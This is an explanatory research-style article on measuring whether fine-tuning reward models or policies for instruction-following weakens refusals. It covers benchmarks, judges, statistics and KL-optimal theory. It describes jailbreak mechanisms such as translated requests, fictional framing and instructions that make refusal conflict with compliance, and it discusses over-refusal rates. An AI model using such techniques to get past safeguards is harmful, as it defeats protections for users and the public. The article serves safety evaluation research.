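# Does fine-tuning for one alignment goal make reward models and language models easier to jailbreak?

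## Reward models, policies and what a jailbreak means for each

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its answers, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt presents a harmful request in a form that gets the model to comply when it would refuse the plain request. Developers also train finished models further, for example to follow instructions more exactly or to sound warmer. This additional training is called further fine-tuning, and each of these behaviours is an alignment dimension. The question is whether further fine-tuning on one dimension weakens the refusals that earlier training put in place.

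The policy is the language model that writes the answers. The reward model is a separate model that scores an answer to a given prompt. The score is meant to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use it to train the policy. A jailbreak takes a different form in each model, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### From text predictor to assistant

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George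 W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, a gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, answers in two sentences and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model the question-and-answer format. Contractors write good answers, and developers train the model to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, this step used about 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to collect preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the training data are noisy.

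The reward model learns from these pairs. It is usually a language model itself. Developers take the fine-tuned model and replace the layer that produces words with one that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. The reward model and the policy have separate weights, and one can fail without the other failing.

To fit the scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe as the common way of converting such comparisons into scores. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The predicted probability that people prefer $y_c$ is

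$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model strongly for pairs it ranks wrongly and very little for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

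The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. No particular score means "harmful", because a reward model can only rank one answer above or below another. The loss also covers only the pairs in the training data, so if a later batch contains no refusals, no term in the loss directly keeps the scores of refusals from changing.

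The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the InstructGPT work) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This matters because, as Lambert points out, the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and a policy can be optimised too far against it. Developers can repeat the cycle by gathering fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers, training a new reward model on them, and then training the policy again.

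Training with verifiable rewards needs no reward model. A program checks the policy's answer, for instance whether a maths result is correct or a word limit is met, and the policy learns from the outcome.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same preference pairs but trains the policy on them directly, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. There is no separate scorer to train or inspect because, as *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes it, the reward model is implicit in the policy's loss.

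### What counts as failure

A policy fails a jailbreak test when it writes a harmful answer. Testers send it a set of prompts, collect its answers, and have a judge decide which are harmful.

A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them, so it can't comply with a harmful request. Testers typically give it a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt and compare the scores. It fails when the harmful answer scores higher.

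As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop's assistant must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A customer asks for the murderer's name and says the reply must be exactly four lines long. One candidate answer is a polite one-line refusal, and the other names the murderer in four lines. The shop's developers then train their reward model further on pairs of answers in which the chosen one always follows the requested format. They save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) halfway through and at the end. The scores below are invented.

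| Checkpoint | Score of refusal | Score of spoiler | Refusal's lead | Predicted chance that people prefer the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.4 | 0.4 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Halfway | 1.5 | 1.3 | +0.2 | 55% |
| End | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.8 | 31% |

At the halfway point, the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but the refusal has lost most of its lead. A test that only counts wrong rankings would show no change. By the end, the order has flipped. This could happen even if none of the new pairs involved a spoiler, as long as four-line answers gained score and one-line answers lost it.

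Suppose the customer asks only "Who did it?", with no format request, and the refusal still ranks higher after training. The failure is then specific to the version with the format request, so a test on plain harmful requests can miss a weakness to jailbreaks.

Whether the flipped ranking affects what a customer sees depends on how the shop uses the scores. The effect is most direct in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes several candidate answers and the system shows the one with the highest score. If a spoiler is among the candidates, it now outscores the refusal. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this use alongside reinforcement learning, where the effect is less direct. The policy has to produce a spoiler during training before the reward model can reward it, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy then moves. A policy can fail even when the reward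 model ranks every pair correctly.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

The spoiler example works because helpfulness and harmlessness, which usually agree, are in conflict. On most prompts the helpful answer is also harmless, but on a harmful request labelers need to be told which aim to put first. Ouyang and colleagues used different priorities for training and evaluation, which looks odd in hindsight. For the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first, saying that the alternative required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. For the final evaluation, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. On harmful requests, the reward model was therefore learning from preferences that partly conflicted with the team's own evaluation criteria.

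*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) calls this conflict "alignment tension". Its opening example is a mild request about an email. A reward model trained only for harmlessness scores a refusal higher than an informative answer, as though the request breached someone's privacy, while models trained for helpfulness, or for both aims, score the informative answer higher.

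Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, the opposite error to giving in to a jailbreak. A reward model makes this error when it scores a needless refusal above a good answer. Tanwar and Atanasova measured both errors with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words in them. On those harmless questions, their harmlessness-only reward models ranked the real answer first just 5.8% of the time, against 91.4% for the helpfulness-only models. On the prompts that deserve a refusal, the harmlessness-only models were right 98.7% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 11.5%. Random guessing would score 50% on either set, so each group did far worse than chance on one of them.

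A falling jailbreak rate on its own is weak evidence of better judgement, since a model that favours refusal everywhere would produce the same figure. Similarly, training that reduces over-refusal may raise the scores of all compliant answers, including harmful ones. Experiments need to report both jailbreaks and over-refusals to distinguish better judgement from a general shift towards refusal or compliance.

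### Four experimental designs

Studies that bear on the question differ in which model they train, and from what starting point.

| Design | Starting point | What the training changes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model | A language model that has never scored answers | The reward model, on one objective | Harmful answer scores above refusal |
| Further-trained reward model | A finished reward model | The same reward model, on one more dimension | More wrong rankings than before |
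| Fine-tuned policy | A finished policy | The policy, directly | More harmful answers than before |
| Policy trained on a changed reward | A policy and an altered reward model | The policy, through the scores | More harmful answers than under the old reward |

The title question compares the further-trained reward model and the fine-tuned policy each with its earlier version. Before the additional training, the reward model had already learned to score refusals highly, and the policy had already learned to refuse.

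Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment belongs in the top row. They trained 54 reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 base models, some on helpfulness pairs only, some on harmlessness pairs only and some on both. The results show what each objective teaches, but they cannot show whether helpfulness training erodes a learned preference for refusals, because the helpfulness-only models started from base models that had no such preference.

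In another experiment, Malik and colleagues built reward models on successive versions of one 8-billion-parameter language model, Tülu 3, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. They trained a new reward model on each version, so the experiment compares the underlying language models and doesn't show what further training does to a reward model. Accuracy on their safety prompts fell from 89.8% with the supervised version to 86.0% with the DPO version, a drop they remark on. The drop is fragile, because it amounts to about 17 of the 450 safety prompts and appears only in the reward models trained on two preference datasets combined. With either dataset alone, the DPO version did slightly better than the supervised one (81.3% against 81.1%, and 90.4% against 88.0%).

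Testing a further-trained reward model, as in the bookshop example, would mean taking a finished model that already ranks refusals above harmful answers, training it on more pairs about one behaviour, and re-running the jailbreak comparison at each checkpoint. The situation is realistic, since Malik and colleagues note that teams can retrain a reward model as the policy improves, starting from an earlier one. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that does this with instruction-following alone and tracks jailbreak failures during training, so evidence on reward models has to come from studies with similar designs.

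Fine-tuned policies are easier to study than reward models because anyone with an open model can train it and read its output. Li and colleagues tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO on a general dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They measured toxicity, stereotypical bias, moral judgement, truthfulness and privacy. The privacy test is the closest to a test of refusal. In it, a user gives the model personal information and stresses that it is private, and the tester then asks the model for it. Leakage rose by 12% on average, mostly during the PPO or DPO step, and Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness pairs made the models more inclined to comply. No prompt in that test tries to disguise the request, so the result is only suggestive evidence about jailbreaks.

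The remaining design tests whether a fault in the reward model carries over into the policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 different reward models and compared the results on nine general tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. But the policy did markedly worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, or was trained on a different set of prompts, even if the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark. An average over general tasks cannot isolate jailbreaks, but these results are a reason to train and test a policy rather than infer its jailbreak rate from its reward model's errors.

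## How jailbreak rates are measured during fine-tuning

Researchers can test a reward model on the same stored answers at every checkpoint, but a language model writes new answers each time, so a judge has to decide which ones are harmful. The judge's errors can be large enough to hide a real change in the jailbreak rate or to make one appear where there is none.

### Scoring a reward model

The misranking rate is the share of harmful test prompts on which a reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one. Take a prompt $x$ with a refusal $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$. The score margin is the refusal's lead, and the misranking rate over $n$ prompts counts the negative margins:

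$$m(x) = r(x, y_s) - r(x, y_h), \qquad \text{misranking rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[m(x_i) < 0].$$

As the bookshop example showed, the margin can shrink well before the order flips, so tracking it gives earlier warning. But further training can also rescale all the scores. If every score doubles, every margin doubles and no ranking changes. Anyone tracking margins should therefore also track them on unrelated pairs, such as good and bad answers to ordinary questions.

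Three public benchmarks have a safety section that works this way. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Its safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them the better answer is a refusal: 100 requests for dangerous content, 100 for offensive content, 136 prompts from a collection called Do-Not-Answer and 154 from XSTest. The other 250 are harmless questions from XSTest, for which the better answer is a real reply.

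In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give each of the 450 safety prompts one refusal and three answers that comply, and the reward model has to rank the refusal first. The prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline, and GPT-4o helped sort the answers using written rubrics. Scores on this format are not comparable with scores on pairs, because a reward model that wins 90% of single comparisons could score anywhere from 70% to 90% here, depending on how often its errors fall on the same prompts.

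*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 284 safety prompts that a model should refuse and 157 that it should answer. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, both written in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. This gives nine pairwise comparisons per prompt. "Hard accuracy" is the accuracy on the three comparisons in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It is useful for studying instruction-following because training on format may teach a reward model to favour elaborate answers regardless of content.

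| Benchmark | Safety prompts | Answers per comparison | Score from guessing | Score from always preferring the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 740 | 2 | 50% | 66% |
| RewardBench 2 | 450 | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| RM-Bench | 441 | 2 | 50% | 64% |

The last column, which follows from the prompt counts, is a reason not to rely on the overall safety score. RewardBench 2's safety part cannot detect over-refusal. The other two can, but only if researchers report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately.

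None of the three benchmarks has a jailbreak score. The safety prompts in RewardBench and RM-Bench are plain requests, and those in RM-Bench average 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short for most disguises. Liu and colleagues did use a jailbreak, but only to make GPT-4o write factually wrong answers for the chat part of RM-Bench. Malik and colleagues report one safety figure, with no separate result for jailbreak prompts. A reward model can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail when a request is disguised. To test for that, a researcher would have to put the harmful requests into jailbreak templates and rescore the same pairs of answers.

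Such a test would have a big advantage over any test of a policy because its answers are fixed. People could label them once, and no judge would have to read new ones at later checkpoints.

### Prompt sets for policies

A policy's attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts to which it gives a harmful answer, according to a stated judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it in a form that makes the hidden choices visible. If the policy gives up to $K$ answers $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iK}$ to prompt $q_i$, and a judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

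$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\big].$$

The result depends on the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge, as well as on the policy.

StrongREJECT, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), contains 313 plain harmful requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Souly and colleagues checked that then-current models from the major providers refused every request and that each request had a verifiable answer. Researchers add the jailbreaks themselves, so they can test each request with and without one and see whether fine-tuning weakened refusal in general or only when a jailbreak is used.

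StrongREJECT also comes with a scoring method. A language model reads the answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0. A non-refusal with ratings of 4 and 2 scores $(0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5$. The formula sensibly measures how much an answer would help an attacker, but it combines the policy's willingness to answer with its ability, which complicates fine-tuning studies. The score can rise because training made the policy a better writer, or fall because training damaged its abilities. Reporting refusals separately helps distinguish changes in willingness from changes in ability.

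*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with about 21,000 plain questions in 66 categories and 5,000 "attack-enhanced" ones. To build the attack-enhanced set, Li, Dong and colleagues asked a group of models the plain questions and dropped those that the models commonly refused. They then applied various jailbreak methods to about 4,000 of the remaining questions, producing some 240,000 candidates, and kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe answers.

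This makes the set a demanding test of defences but hard to use for measuring change. Gemini gave safe answers to only about 20% of the attack-enhanced questions, which leaves little room to observe a further drop in safety. The selection also relied on the benchmark's own judge, MD-Judge, so it probably favoured questions whose answers that judge wrongly flags. The attacked questions started out as ones that models seldom refused, so the gap between the plain and attack-enhanced scores doesn't isolate the effect of the jailbreaks. Comparing each attacked question with its own plain version would isolate that effect better.

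Researchers can measure over-refusal with XSTest's harmless questions, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. *XSTest* (2023) attributes needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which models react to certain words and phrases rather than to the request. System prompts, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, also changed the results, though not consistently, so a study that compares checkpoints has to keep them the same throughout.

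A prompt set can also contain requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. If fine-tuning makes a language model more willing to answer harmless prompts like these, the attack success rate rises even though the model has produced nothing harmful.

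### Choosing and checking the judge

The simplest judge is a keyword search, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Other studies use a classifier trained on labelled answers, or a general language model with written instructions. To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same answers and count the disagreements in each direction.

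Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with the median label from five people on 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword search scored answers 0.48 too high on average, while GPT-4o-mini with the StrongREJECT instructions was off by 0.01. Keyword search's ranking of the jailbreak methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). Their explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse, so many non-refusals are useless.

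In a more extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three small models, and translated the answers back into English. The attack success rate was 96.0% when measured by keyword search, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by the language model Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT criteria. They reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. The classifier wasn't consistently more lenient than Qwen3-30B. On an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier found no successes, while Qwen3-30B found a success rate of 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance and didn't validate the Qwen3 judge independently, but these limitations hardly affect a gap as large as the one between 96.0% and 2.7%.

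Language models make better judges than keyword lists, though they often disagree with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026) describes two newly released judges whose attack success rates differed by about 30% on the same two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual answers, so it reports its results under several judges. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), however, judges gave final answers exactly the same severity rating as a human 86.7% of the time, and they correlated with people slightly better than people did with each other (0.82 against 0.78). That check used only 80 examples, so the 86.7% figure has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way.

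For a study of fine-tuning, the judge's average accuracy matters less than whether it makes the same errors before and after training. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, the judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 answers. It flagged 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. In all 43 wrongly flagged answers, the model clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. Training for helpfulness or warmth could plausibly produce more refusals of this kind, which would raise the measured attack success rate even though the model still refused.

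*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) offers direct evidence that judge error can differ between the two conditions in a comparison. It tested AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95.5% of answers without memory and 86.8% of answers with it, and most of the errors were false alarms. The judge attributed 161 unsafe cases to the memory, but the annotator confirmed only 81 of them, so about half of the apparent effect was judge error.

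Researchers should therefore check the judge on answers from the first and last checkpoints separately. They also need a label for broken output, since fine-tuning can make a policy produce nonsense. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) uses the label "invalid". In Swahili, GPT-4o applied it to 94 of 311 answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, which a study with only two labels would have had to call safe or unsafe. The paper also compared the judge with human labeling on 300 answers from fine-tuned models. GPT-4o counted 150 as unsafe, against 136 by human count. Similar totals can still hide disagreement on individual answers, because false alarms and misses cancel out.

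### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it.

Judge error threatens the validity of the measurement. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. With one answer per prompt, the expected measured rate is

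$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true jailbreak rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. If the two systems were checkpoints of one policy, the measured rate would rise by 14 points even though the true rate had not changed.

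False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, because most answers are then safe. At a true rate of 10%, each extra percentage point of FPR adds 0.9 points to the measured rate. If researchers have human labels from both checkpoints, they can estimate the judge's error rates for each and solve for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

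The number of attempts per prompt changes what a jailbreak rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison where one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack counted as a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second had only one try. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in 392 is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect without a jailbreak. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when they made 50 plain requests once each, but when they repeated each request 100 times, half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer, as judged by Qwen3.

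Keeping $K$ fixed is necessary but not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are. The jailbreak rate for a single answer stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed as randomness increased. Fine-tuning can also change how varied a policy's answers are, so the two rates could change differently between checkpoints, and a study should report both.

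Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report a spread of results because jailbreak success varies substantially with choices such as the template and the number of conversation rounds. Some attacks search for a string of characters that works on a particular model. If researchers reuse strings found on the starting policy, later checkpoints may look safer only because the strings were tailored to that policy. Repeating the search at every checkpoint avoids this, but then the prompts differ between checkpoints, so it makes sense to test with both reused and newly found strings.

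### What a checkpoint study needs

A sound study uses the same prompts, judge and generation settings at every checkpoint, including the one before further training starts. It also needs a control run, in which the same starting model trains for equally long on neutral data, because some loss of refusal may have nothing to do with what the data teach. For a reward model learning instruction-following, the neutral data could be the same number of ordinary preference pairs, of similar length, in which neither answer follows instructions better. If the misranking rate rises from 10% to 14% in the main run and from 10% to 13% in the control, only one percentage point of the rise is attributable to instruction-following.

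Researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, which set things like the order of the training data. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that several well-known improvements in reasoning shrank or disappeared under matched conditions. They also recommend repeated runs, along with matched sampling budgets and tests of whether small changes to the judge's prompt alter the result.

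Capability should be reported alongside jailbreak and over-refusal results. Tu and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained on reasoning examples. The number of factual questions left unanswered fell from 2,492 to 76, but accuracy on the questions that both models attempted barely changed (17.4% against 17.5%). The trained model was more willing to answer but no more accurate, and a shift like that could also raise a jailbreak rate.

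The closest published example on policies is *Objective Matters* by Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned five small open models with six training methods and measured the attack success rate as training grew from 25,000 tokens to up to 800,000. They used five jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and the same classifier as judge throughout, and also reported task accuracy and 95% confidence intervals. Their three main measures were capability, jailbreak vulnerability and undesirable personality traits, and did not include over-refusal. A reward-model version of this design would measure the misranking rate of reward models instead of the attack success rate of policies.

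Such a design depends on keeping the intermediate checkpoints, and developers often keep only the one with the lowest validation loss. This is the error on held-out examples of the behaviour they are training, so it may contain no information about jailbreaks. Here is an invented run:

| Training steps | Validation loss | Misranking rate on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.41 | 10% |
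| 1,000 | 0.38 | 14% |
| 1,500 | 0.40 | 21% |

A developer who saves only the checkpoint at 1,000 steps sees that the jailbreak rate rose from 10% to 14%, but can't tell whether stopping earlier would have avoided the increase. The full record shows that about four fifths of the improvement in validation loss came without any increase in the jailbreak rate, and that another 500 steps would have made the increase much larger.

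### Testing whether a change is real

Suppose the 10% and 14% come from the same 300 prompts, so that failures rise from 30 to 42. A common test treats the two rates as independent samples. The pooled rate is 12%, and

$$z = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88 \times \left(\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{300}\right)}} \approx 1.5.$$

The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed, is about 0.13. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the rise isn't statistically significant.

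But the samples aren't independent, because each prompt appears twice. Matching the results prompt by prompt gives more information:

| | Passes at 1,000 steps | Fails at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the start | 250 | 20 |
| Failed at the start | 8 | 22 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose result changed. If training had no effect, newly broken and newly fixed prompts should be about equally common. With 20 broken and 8 fixed, the statistic is

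$$\frac{(20 - 8)^2}{20 + 8} \approx 5.1,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.02. An exact version of the test, safer with counts this small, gives about 0.04. The paired test detects a change that the independent one misses because it removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. A paper that reports only the two percentages leaves readers unable to run it, so studies should publish results for each prompt.

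How the researcher chose the prompts can bias even a paired test. A policy's answers vary between attempts, so some prompts will switch between refusal and compliance by chance. Normally this adds equally to the switches in each direction. But if the researcher kept only prompts that the starting policy refused, they can only switch to compliance, and all of the random variation looks like damage. Selecting prompts on which the starting policy failed makes the variation look like improvement. Jailbreak versions of the same request also shouldn't count as independent prompts, since a policy that complies with one may well comply with the others.

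A significant result here means that these two checkpoints differ. The number of training seeds matters more than the number of prompts for judging whether the same training would make another run easier to jailbreak.

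## The theory of why training on one behaviour can weaken refusal

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact optimal solution. We can use it to work out when rewarding one behaviour will also change how often a policy refuses. The solution covers only the prompts used in training. Researchers have proposed three further explanations of jailbreaks, which lead to different predictions about fine-tuning.

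### How a reward shifts the odds of complying

For a prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A small $\beta$ makes it cheap to move away from the starting policy. Now define

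$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is each answer's old probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) both start from this known result.

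Suppose that all complying answers to a harmful prompt earn one reward and all refusals another. Dividing the two probabilities cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(\text{comply})}{\pi^*(\text{refuse})} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})} + \frac{r_{\text{comply}} - r_{\text{refuse}}}{\beta}.$$

The log-odds of complying rise by the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Here is what that does to a policy that starts by complying with 5% of attacks:

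| Reward gap | $\beta$ | Odds of complying multiplied by | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in favour of compliance | 0.5 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 1 in favour of compliance | 0.2 | 148 | 89% |
| 1 in favour of refusal | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.7% |

The same training can strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on whether refusing or complying gets the higher reward. The reason for the difference in reward doesn't matter, so an extra point for good formatting changes the odds of refusal as much as an extra point for harmful content.

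The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Cho and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for a 7-billion-parameter one. If a correct answer earns one point, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$ or more, so the model would effectively never give a wrong one. Their trained models still got many maths problems wrong, so real training ends far short of the optimum.

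### When safety stays the same

Let $s(y)$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let $w(y) = \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ be the factor by which training reweights an answer. The new safety rate is the average of $s \cdot w$ divided by the average of $w$, both taken over the starting policy's answers. Rearranging gives the central result of Cho and colleagues:

$$\text{change in safety} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\text{mean of } w}.$$

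Their theorem gives this as an upper limit on the change, but the proof in their appendix shows that the change equals this limit. In the first row of the table above, the mean of $w$ is 1.32 and the covariance is −0.30, so safety falls by 0.23, from 95% to 72%.

If reward and safety are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed verifiable reward meets this condition because it is zero outside its own task. For example, a program that checks maths results gives every answer to a harmful request a score of zero, so the reward doesn't favour compliance over refusal. They found little overall change in harmfulness in models trained with maths and coding rewards.

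They also offer a fallback limit for cases where independence fails, based on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For the same row of the table, this limit is 1.06, which provides little reassurance because a rate that runs from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway.

Independence is much harder to defend when the reward is for following instructions. Suppose the bookshop from the earlier example replaces its reward model with a program that gives one point to any answer exactly four lines long. The four-line spoiler earns the point and the one-line refusal doesn't, so the reward is correlated with revealing spoilers even though the program doesn't check for them.

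How much this matters depends on how often refusals pass the check. In the next table, the policy again starts at 5% compliance, and 60% of its complying answers have the right format. The pass rates are invented.

| Share of refusals that pass the check | Compliance at $\beta = 0.5$ | Compliance at $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 0% | 20% | 82% |

When refusals pass as often as complying answers, compliance doesn't change. When a tenth of refusals pass, compliance rises but can't exceed 24%, however small $\beta$ gets, because a four-line refusal can also earn the reward. The reward can push compliance towards 100% only when no refusal passes. A polite refusal can satisfy an instruction to write four lines, but not an instruction never to decline.

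All of this applies only to prompts in the training set, because the reward and the KL penalty are averaged over those prompts and the objective does not depend on how the model responds to others. Instruction-following data may contain no harmful requests, in which case training can change refusal only through the weights that all prompts share.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies to answer harmless requests that the policies had at first refused. The policies also became more willing to answer harmful requests, but only if the change on the harmless ones was large and the model couldn't fit the training examples through a surface shortcut. The researchers ran each condition of their main comparison once, so the finding relies on the large differences between conditions. The harmless requests were also designed to provoke refusals. A policy already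 answers most ordinary instruction-following prompts, so by this account training on them should weaken refusal of harmful requests less. Wang and colleagues did find comparatively modest damage from ordinary harmless data.

### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argue that many jailbreaks work by making refusal conflict with following instructions and continuing text plausibly, both of which training also rewarded. A jailbreak can add a harmless-looking instruction that a refusal would break, such as to begin with an eager phrase or to avoid words common in refusals. Training to follow instructions then favours compliance. Once an answer has opened cooperatively, a sudden refusal would also be an unlikely continuation of the text.

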